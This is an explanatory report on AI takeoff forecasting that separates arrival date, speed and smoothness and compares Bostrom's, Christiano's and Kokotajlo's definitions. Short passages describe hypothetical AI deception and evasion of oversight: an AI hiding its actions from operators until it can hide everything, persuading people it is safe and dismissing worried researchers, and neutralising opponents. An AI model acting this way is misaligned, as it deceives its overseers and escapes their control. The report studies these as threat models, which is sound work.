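# AI takeoff: how speed, smoothness and arrival date get confused

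## Three questions: when, how fast and how smoothly

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a modest level of ability, often about that of a skilled human, to a much more powerful one. The idea comes from AI forecasting, a small field in which researchers, economists and professional forecasters estimate when machines will reach particular abilities and what will happen next. They argue about when advanced AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve around that time, and whether it will improve steadily or in jumps. People have used "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" to label answers to all three questions, and writers disagree about what is slow in a "slow takeoff".

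Most of the discussion refers to two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has a sharp boundary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Another is based on AI's effect on society rather than its abilities, and requires a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who wants to time a takeoff therefore has to specify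 which milestone starts it and which ends it.

The main reason to expect something unusual between the milestones is that AI can do AI research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes this in terms of shares of labour. A coding assistant might do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, a more advanced system 5 or 50 percent, and an AGI, by definition, all of it. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then takes 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so progress runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The speedup is too small to notice at 1 percent, but progress is twice as fast at 50 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. Real research also needs computers for experiments, which AI labour does not supply, so the true gain could be well below this. But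 each faster round produces a better AI, which can do a larger share of the next round.

AI researchers take this feedback seriously but are unsure of it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Part of the feedback loop can now be measured. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent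 of the current acceleration.

### One curve, three properties

A curve on a graph can show the capability of the best AI system over time. One horizontal line marks the start milestone, and a higher one marks the end milestone. A timeline is a forecast of the year in which the curve crosses one of these lines. The time between the two crossings is the takeoff's duration, and a shorter duration means a faster takeoff. Continuity, or smoothness, describes whether the curve follows its own earlier trend or jumps above it.

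A discontinuity is a jump well above the trend. The standard way to measure its size is to count the years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, quotes this method from Katja Grace, the lead author of the researcher survey. If a measure has been rising by 10 points a year and one new system adds 50 points at once, the jump is worth five years. The method depends on a judgement about which trend to extend. The catalogue gives the example of a forecaster in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous hundred years. The forecast would have been badly wrong, because technological progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth.

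A smooth curve can also be very steep. If the yearly gains on some measure have doubled every year for a decade, an enormous gain in the eleventh year would fit the pattern. Some critics of the phrase "continuous takeoff" preferred "gradual" or "incremental" because a mathematically continuous function can rise almost vertically.

Three invented worlds show how the properties come apart.

| | Crosses the start milestone | Crosses the end milestone | Duration | Path |
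|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year | smooth |
| World B | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years | three jumps |
| World C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year | smooth |

Worlds A and B tie for the earliest start, but A reaches the end milestone nine years before B. A and C tie for the fastest takeoff, at one year each, and for the smoothest. B's takeoff is the slowest and the only one with jumps.

World B is easy to misdescribe because its takeoff is slow by the clock but happens in three sudden jumps, with years of little change between them. In World C, takeoff starts fifteen years later and takes only twelve months, but it follows the earlier trend throughout. The worlds call for different preparations, since people in C have a long time to get ready but almost none to react, while people in B have a decade to react but cannot predict the next jump from the trend.

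The fast takeoffs in the table are also the smooth ones, but only because of the examples chosen. If B climbed steadily from 2030 to 2040 instead of jumping, its dates and duration would stay the same. If its three jumps all came within a single year, B would be as fast as A but still jumpy.

AI capabilities can also jump without any AI improving itself. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes part of a larger model of AI risk, treats the feedback from AI research, the jumps around human-level AI and the speed of takeoff as separate outputs. An early AI design might be of little use until someone adds the last missing part, which would then produce a jump. A jump would also follow if the world already had far more computing hardware than AGI needs, because developers could scale up the first working design at once.

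Any combination of date, speed and smoothness is logically possible, but the three may still be causally linked. For example, if AI strongly accelerates AI research, takeoff would be shorter. A weaker form of the same feedback before AGI would make AGI arrive sooner, so the date and the speed could move together. Whether such a link exists, and in which direction, depends on how AI research works and can't be determined from the definitions.

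Some people expect AI to arrive early but take off slowly. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk from AI expect AGI very soon but expect it to take a very long time to transform the real world. The post calls both expectations "timelines", one short and one long, though the first is about a date and the second is about a duration.

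### A date needs a milestone

The answer to "When will AI arrive?" depends on what counts as arriving, and small differences in wording can change it a great deal. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues; the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. Of these researchers, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a question about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

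The gap between the two events was 69 years in this survey, 104 years in the 2022 survey and more than 60 years in the 2016 survey. It should be small, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the difficulties of automation to mind.

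Respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions included an instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out.

Even for the same milestone, the forecast date depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years. For machines doing every task, the date with a 50 percent chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

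Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers separately what would follow once machines can do every task. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and a 60 percent chance for thirty years later. These answers, not the gap between 2047 and 2116, show how fast researchers expect takeoff to be. The two-year figure was also 10 percent in 2016 and 2022, even though the expected date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 to 2060 to 2047 over the three surveys.

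A single capability can have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when it first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it in ordinary products and workflows, and from when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after adoption began. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because companies can deliver software instantly over the internet, but the dates still need separate forecasts.

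The survey's medians illustrate the effect of wording, but they are a poor guide to what forecasters now expect. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Individual forecasters mostly moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which warns that they all define AGI differently.

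Recent forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. The panel's definition required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. They mean roughly the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. A company could reach that point well before AI outperformed professionals in law or medicine, so the two forecasts do not contradict each other.

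The forecasts do also disagree in substance. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or exceed the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than the panel's in most respects, yet the panel's median expert gave only a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) traces the dispute to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts at virtually everything. METR's measurements at Anthropic are evidence about the automation of AI research, but they don't show whether an automated AI researcher could quickly master everything else, which may depend on collecting data in fields far from AI. This disagreement is about takeoff speed, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the date of the superhuman AI researcher.

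Forecasters usually call an early date a "short timeline", which is easy to mistake for a short takeoff. In the rest of this report, "early" and "late" refer to dates, "smooth" and "jumpy" refer to paths on a stated measure, and durations are the number of months or years between two named milestones. "Slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" appear in quotation marks and mean what the cited author meant by them.

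## Two meanings of "slow takeoff": Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economy

Two influential definitions of takeoff speed measure different things. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it by how long AI takes to get from human level to far above it. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposes a test based on how quickly the world economy grows. A takeoff can therefore be "slow" by one definition and not by the other.

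Bostrom's clock starts when an AI system is roughly as capable as a human and stops when one is strongly superintelligent. He set the second milestone very high. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his wording, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal", so an AI that merely outperformed every individual expert would not stop the clock. A takeoff is "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between two categories.)

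Bostrom chose these lengths of time based on what people could do in them. Over decades, governments could react, and developers could test a series of slightly more powerful systems without everything depending on any one of them. In a takeoff of a few hours, hardly anyone outside the project could respond, so the outcome would depend much more on what happened inside it. Some critics would rather measure takeoff by the work needed to make the systems safe. Whether two years is enough depends on how hard that problem is, but nobody knows how to measure the work in advance.

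Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth, without reference to human-level AI or superintelligence. A takeoff is "slow" if world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and "fast" if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

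Doubling times are easier to picture as growth rates. Output that doubles in *n* years grows on average by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. That is 9 percent a year if it doubles in eight years, 19 percent in four, 41 percent in two and 100 percent in one. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years of growth averaging about six times today's rate.

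Christiano's test follows from his argument that a weaker AI will transform the world before the most powerful AI exists. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first. It would bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would. This is also why he says that a slower takeoff means faster progress, since the weaker AI would already be speeding up growth before the better one arrives.

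Suppose companies use AI below human level throughout the economy, and world output doubles between the start of 2032 and the start of 2036. A laboratory then builds the first human-level AI, and eighteen months later it has a strongly superintelligent one. Output soon doubles again within a year. Takeoff is "slow" for Christiano, because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, but "moderate" for Bostrom. If the transition from human-level to strongly superintelligent AI took three days instead of eighteen months, takeoff would be "fast" for Bostrom and still "slow" for Christiano.

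The labels can also differ in the opposite direction. Thirty years could pass between human-level AI and strong superintelligence, while regulation keeps AI out of most industries and output grows at its usual 3 percent a year. If governments then lifted the restrictions and output doubled within a year, the takeoff would be "slow" by Bostrom's definition and "fast" by Christiano's.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation, gives the two ideas separate names. "Capabilities takeoff speed" is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and "impact takeoff speed" is how quickly AI's impact on the world increases over the same period. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can diverge if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it.

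### A toy economy

AI could also improve steadily for years and still fail Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff. The online post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that this is quite likely. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a much larger part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows faster, it will eventually make up most of the economy, but for a long time it will be too small to affect the total. By the time it shows up in the growth figures, AI may be close to transforming everything.

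Christiano replied in the discussion under the post with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and total output is the sum of what people and AIs produce. He worked through the case where AI output triples every year, but the model works for any growth rate.

Let human output stay fixed at 1, and let AI output be *a* and multiply by *g* each year. Total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year later. It exactly doubles over the year when

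1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

The first one-year doubling therefore starts when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2) times human output. If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because the human part of the economy isn't growing. Christiano's test compares total output at the start of the first one-year doubling with total output four years earlier, when AI output was smaller by a factor of *g*⁴.

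| Yearly growth of AI output (*g*) | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Growth of total output over the four years before | Christiano's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | "slow" |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | "fast", by a hair |
| 5-fold | 0.33 | 1.33-fold | "fast" |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | "fast" |

With *g* at 2.5, total output grows by 7 percent, 17 percent, 36 percent and 67 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the acceleration would be obvious well in advance. With *g* at 10, it grows by about 0.01 percent, 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 11 percent in those four years, and then by 100 percent. An economist who watched only total output would have about one year of warning. Someone who watched AI output alone would have seen it grow tenfold every year on record.

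Christiano's case, tripling, is very close to the boundary of about 2.97. He says that tripling gives more than a doubling over the previous four years. The table shows slightly less because it leaves out growth in human output, which he includes. Growth of half a percent a year in human output is enough to make up the difference.

AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in every row of the table. Only the steepness differs, yet the label changes from "slow" to "fast". The fast rows are as continuous as the slow one, although Sarma and colleagues describe Christiano's "slow" takeoff as "continuous rather than discontinuous". A jumpy path can also count as "slow" under Christiano's test. If output rose by 50 percent in one week and by 40 percent in another week three years later, it would have doubled within four years without doubling in any single year. Smoothness needs its own measure,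 such as Katja Grace's count of how many years of past progress a jump equals.

In the toy economy, two takeoffs near the boundary can get different labels even though people living through them would barely notice the difference. If AI output grows 2.9-fold a year, total output rises 2.08-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is "slow". If it grows 3.1-fold a year, total output rises 1.89-fold in those four years, so the takeoff is "fast".

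The test requires the four-year doubling to come "before" the first one-year doubling, which could mean that it must end before the other begins or only before the other ends. The table uses the stricter reading. On the looser one, the four-year interval can include most of the one-year interval and most of its growth. Even with *g* at 10, output doubles over a four-year interval that ends about eleven months into the one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as "slow". Almost any economy that had grown at all beforehand would pass unless output jumped suddenly, so the test would be nearly useless on this reading. People who have applied the test generally use the stricter one.

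### From the toy to the real economy

When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought the economic output of general-purpose AI was more than tripling each year. Taken literally, the model would then predict a "fast" takeoff. But he also listed several ways the real economy differs from the model, and he expects most of them to make takeoff slower.

The most important is that people and AIs are not perfect substitutes, and together they produce more than the sum of what they would produce apart. AI therefore raises output before it can replace anyone, and later the tasks that only people can do hold growth back. Christiano thought even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of it, the difference between AIs and people in how long a task they can handle, would be enough to make takeoff clearly "slow". Another participant in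 the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said that changing their mind on this would make them expect a slow takeoff.

Research needs computers and experiments as well as labour, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double its speed. Some of AI's recent growth came from rapid increases in investment, which become harder to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

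Other differences from the model would make takeoff faster. Almost all AI systems might work on AI research, while only a tiny share of people do. If half of AI's output went back into improving AI, progress would start to accelerate when AIs could do the work of millions of people, long before they could do the work of billions. The value of an additional AI worker may also rise sharply as AI gets better, which would speed up economic growth even if the technology improved at a steady rate.

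Christiano's forecast moved towards "fast". He originally gave a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff by his definition, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate, puts his figure at about a third. In his reply he raised it to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put the chance of a really abrupt takeoff, in which AI seems to leap straight from weak to overwhelming, below 10 percent and falling. The higher number therefore mostly reflects where he drew the line, and is a smaller concession to people who expect sudden change than it might appear.

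Christiano thought the biggest open question was how much revenue general-purpose AI would earn before it transformed the economy. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars first, takeoff would very likely be "slow". If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as "slow" would depend on how accountants valued speculative investments in AI. A laboratory's research might be worth little at current prices but an enormous amount given what it led to. He expected some reasonable measures of output to show a "fast" takeoff and others a "slow" one.

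### Historical precedents

Christiano's test uses only output, so it can be applied to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in *n* years without having already doubled in 4*n* years or less. It used the strict reading, in which the longer doubling ends before the shorter one begins.

AI Impacts found two cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably without any earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. For the second case, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from very sparse records. At the growth rate before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The Industrial Revolution was not one of the two cases, so by this standard it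 was a "slow" takeoff.

These results are rough because the estimates of ancient output come mostly from a single dataset and, according to a May 2020 note on the page, the spreadsheet behind the search was temporarily wrong. The results still suggest that a "fast" takeoff would be very unusual but not unprecedented.

When Christiano's test is extended to other scales, it measures how abruptly growth speeds up, whereas Bostrom's clock measures elapsed time. An economy that takes a thousand years to double grows by only about 0.07 percent a year, but it can count as "fast" under the extended test if growth was even slower before. If every event in history had happened a hundred times faster, the extended test would give the same results, but every duration on Bostrom's clock would be a hundredth as long.

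### Output and the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before output begins to grow unusually fast.

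Kokotajlo argues that certain AI abilities would cause faster growth after a delay, while companies build factories, design products and compete with established firms. AI abilities would also cause the point of no return, but perhaps different abilities and after a different delay. Using output as a proxy for the point of no return therefore requires showing that the two sets of abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar, and he sees no good reason to expect either.

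He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. The skills needed to gain political or military power may be easier to develop than those needed to transform every industry. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. An AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade the right people that it was safe and that researchers who disagreed were paranoid.

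Kokotajlo compares this with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began only around 1760, and world output did not really take off until about 1850. In his view, the rest of the world had already passed its point of no return. The analogy works only if growth was still ordinary in 1700, which is doubtful. By common estimates, world population grew by about 0.18 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, twice the rate of the five centuries before. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

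Instead of output, Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. It is slower to the extent that

- smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one;
- the important AI systems differ from one another, and are not all copies of the same model;
- many people are worried about the risks;
- progress is spread across many projects;
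- the world has already become strange, with new technologies and many important things happening quickly.

Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show how his definition and Christiano's can give different results. In one, companies need several years to spread each new technology through the economy. Weaker AI systems are profitable and alarming, and small failures are common. Everyone is paying attention by the time a really dangerous AI appears, so takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition. But the economy has not caught up when AI research suddenly accelerates, and growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30 percent, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition.

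In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralises its opponents, with few of the warnings on the list. It is too expensive to change the economy much at first, and shortages of computing power and restrictions on its use limit its economic effect further. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is "slow" by Christiano's definition, although Kokotajlo considers it fast.

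These scenarios are hypothetical, and Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could instead come years after growth accelerates. His argument requires only that the gap could be large in either direction, which is hard to dispute. A growth forecast is therefore not a reliable guide to how much warning people will have.

An economic measure still has advantages. Statistical agencies publish output figures for nearly every country without help from AI companies, whereas Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity measures and records of code changes, belongs to the laboratories. Output also has a long historical record for comparison, and forecasters can score predictions about it. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question based on Christiano's test. Kokotajlo admits that his list lacks such precise criteria,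 but he would rather refine a vague definition than use a precise one that measures the wrong thing.

Christiano's choice of measure also makes more sense if his view of AI is correct. He expects growth and military power to rise together, in which case output is a fair guide to both. A reader who thinks a laboratory could gain enormous power while the economy stays the same will reject both his forecast and his measure for that reason. So the argument over the definition is partly an argument about how AI will develop.

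Output has a weakness even as an economic measure. Suppose a typical basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper but leaves the other half unchanged. The basket now costs $55. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost just over $50. The second technology is far more powerful, but it looks only slightly better by this measure because the things AI can't yet make cheaply account for most of the total.

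### Other definitions, and the disagreement that remains

Time and output are only two of the things people have meant by takeoff speed. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen usages, several of which are not about speed.

The oldest dispute that "slow takeoff" covers was mainly about whether takeoff would be local or global. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", or "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. His original mechanism was an AI that repeatedly improves itself, though he later said this wasn't necessary. The economist Robin Hanson replied that no single project or small group of projects was likely to get so far ahead of everyone else. People came to call Hanson's position "slow takeoff", but a global takeoff can be as fast as a local one, and Hanson thought that machine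 intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

The researcher Eric Drexler expects many specialised AI services instead of one system that does everything, and he treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end of the range, the whole world works to improve a system, as it already does with ordinary technology, and at the other a single system improves only itself. Under this view, no single day marks the start of AI self-improvement, so a definition that measures takeoff from that day would not work.

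Tobias Baumann, who writes about AI risk, also avoids fixed milestones. AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others, so "human level" may not be one moment. He would measure how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world economy rises. He also allows for a year to count for more when the economy is growing quickly ("economic time") or when society is changing quickly ("political time"). In political time, a five-year takeoff during upheaval might be longer than a ten-year takeoff in a quiet period.

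The catalogue adds "no takeoff", a future in which AI never pushes growth to very high levels, such as more than 30 percent a year. Christiano's definition doesn't cover this case, because it compares a four-year doubling with a one-year doubling that may never happen. Superintelligence could still exist in this future, even with the economy growing at its ordinary rate.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions account for some of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Sarma and colleagues base this judgement on a review of the literature, and nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

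Sarma and colleagues therefore fix one meaning, how fast capabilities improve after human level, and treat the effect on the economy as a separate question. That leaves three positions. The first is that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and the path to far superhuman AI will take years and be visible throughout. The second is that automated research could compress years of progress into weeks or months inside a laboratory, before outsiders notice. The third is that shortages of hardware, data or new ideas will limit progress however much AI helps, so a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence.

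Better evidence about how much AI research is done by AI could narrow this dispute. If that share rises quickly, rapid improvement becomes more plausible, but Sarma and colleagues caution that more automation does not guarantee more progress. If each advance is harder to find than the last, laboratories may have to automate more and more of their work just to maintain the current pace.

The difference between the definitions matters when people argue about how closely AI's economic effects will follow its abilities. Sarma and colleagues report that those who expect gradual improvement generally think the two will move together, because companies will deploy each advance before the next one arrives. Those who expect rapid improvement think the two could separate almost completely. If economic effects do follow abilities closely, Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test will usually give the same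 answer about how abrupt a takeoff was. Otherwise, a laboratory could go from human-level AI to superintelligence while economic growth still looked normal.

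## Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether a slower takeoff means earlier change

Christiano's 2018 essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to it in September 2021, first in a running commentary on the essay and then in an online argument with Christiano. MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November.

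Christiano thinks weaker AI will transform the world before superintelligence exists (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On this view, a slower takeoff means earlier change, because at any date before superintelligence the world has changed more than it would have if little happened until the end. A graph illustrates this with a "slow" line that starts to rise early and climbs gradually, and a "fast" line that stays low for much longer and then shoots up. The "slow" line is higher until superintelligence arrives.

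Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". He replied that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date than other people do. In his view, those effects are early only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, and that date depends on what a forecaster believes about how intelligence scales. In the graph he considered correct, the "slow" line starts to rise shortly before the "fast" line peaks, and reaches its peak later.

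### Lining up the curves

Suppose that in a gradual world AI first has a noticeable effect in 2030 and superintelligence arrives in 2045, with the change spread evenly over those fifteen years. In an abrupt world, the same change takes two years. Anyone comparing the two worlds has to decide when those two years happen.

| | AI first matters | Superintelligence | Change complete by 2035 | Change complete by 2040 |
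|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual world | 2030 | 2045 | 33% | 67% |
| Abrupt world, same superintelligence date | 2043 | 2045 | 0% | 0% |
| Abrupt world, same starting date | 2030 | 2032 | 100% | 100% |
| Abrupt world, neither date shared | 2038 | 2040 | 0% | 100% |

If both worlds reach superintelligence in 2045, Christiano is right, and the gradual world is ahead from 2030 until then. If AI starts to matter in 2030 in both worlds, Yudkowsky is right, and the gradual world takes thirteen years longer to reach superintelligence. If the abrupt world's change runs from 2038 to 2040, the gradual world is ahead until early 2039 and behind after that.

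Christiano's heading is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date whatever the speed of takeoff. Holding that date fixed is reasonable for someone who has estimated it separately, perhaps from the computing power required, and wants to know what the preceding years will be like. Yudkowsky's reply is about the combinations of beliefs that people actually hold, though he gave no survey of them. Lining up the curves at today's date, as he does, has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about AI, because today's date is the same in every forecast.

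Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree to some extent about the speed of takeoff, but most of their argument is about what the world would look like before it. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, suggests discussing the two questions separately and expresses doubt that the two sides disagree about speed. But Christiano thought that when AI's output in a field caught up with people's, its impact would take about a year to double, not weeks. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour.

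### Smooth technology, abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an extremely powerful one, but he denies that its effect must be only slightly smaller. His main example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it was still no use as a source of power.

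The arithmetic of a chain reaction shows how this can happen. If each neutron produces *k* new neutrons on average, one neutron has *k*^10,000 descendants after 10,000 generations. When *k* is 0.999, that is about 1/22,000 of a neutron, so the reaction has died out. Raising *k* by 0.2 percent, to 1.001, gives about 22,000 neutrons, and the number is still growing.

But a pile just below the threshold gives some warning. With a steady outside supply of neutrons, it multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone with a neutron counter would see the threshold coming, but how long they had to prepare would depend on how fast the builders were raising *k*. Similarly, Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it doesn't specify how long the warning would last. Yudkowsky pointed out that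 "before" could mean five years or five days.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but only someone who already knew the right measure could have seen that.

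Yudkowsky gave two further reasons why steady technical progress might not produce steady effects. One is that a small gain in an AI's ability to hide its actions could cause a large strategic change in its behaviour. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, it would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. Once it could hide everything, it might act immediately.

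The other reason is regulation. Yudkowsky argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and then have to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would change little. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators ended the world. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to use AI for factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors.

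An AI's effects can lag behind its abilities even if it isn't dangerous. *My AI Opinions* gives only a 25 percent chance that AGI would spread through society in less than three years, and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten. If those odds are about right and superintelligence follows AGI within two years, most of AGI's economic effect would come after superintelligence, however smoothly the technology improved. Christiano's case is weakest here, because his test counts effects on the economy.

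Yudkowsky asked Christiano to name the cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95 percent of its ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions. Christiano replied that he had no strong view on whether earlier systems have most of the same ingredients. His case rests on what those systems could do. If an AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, then years before it there was an AI that could have done so in a month, and that one would have got there first.

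### Chimpanzees and usefulness

Human evolution is the hardest precedent for Christiano to explain. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans, in Yudkowsky's phrase, but far less than 10 percent of the effect humans have on the world.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness in this sense. Science and technology hardly mattered in their surroundings, so although a few simple changes might have made them far better at both, selection did not favour those changes. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find such improvements early and usefulness should rise fairly steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap overnight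 when it finally does, but a company that cared about profit would have had a sales department from the start.

Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people optimise for generality directly, but he thought Christiano's explanation missed the important part of the example. Evolution selected human ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, a fairly small change to a brain must be able to open up a huge range of new abilities. He took this to be a fact about what kinds of minds are possible, which holds whatever the designer is trying to do.

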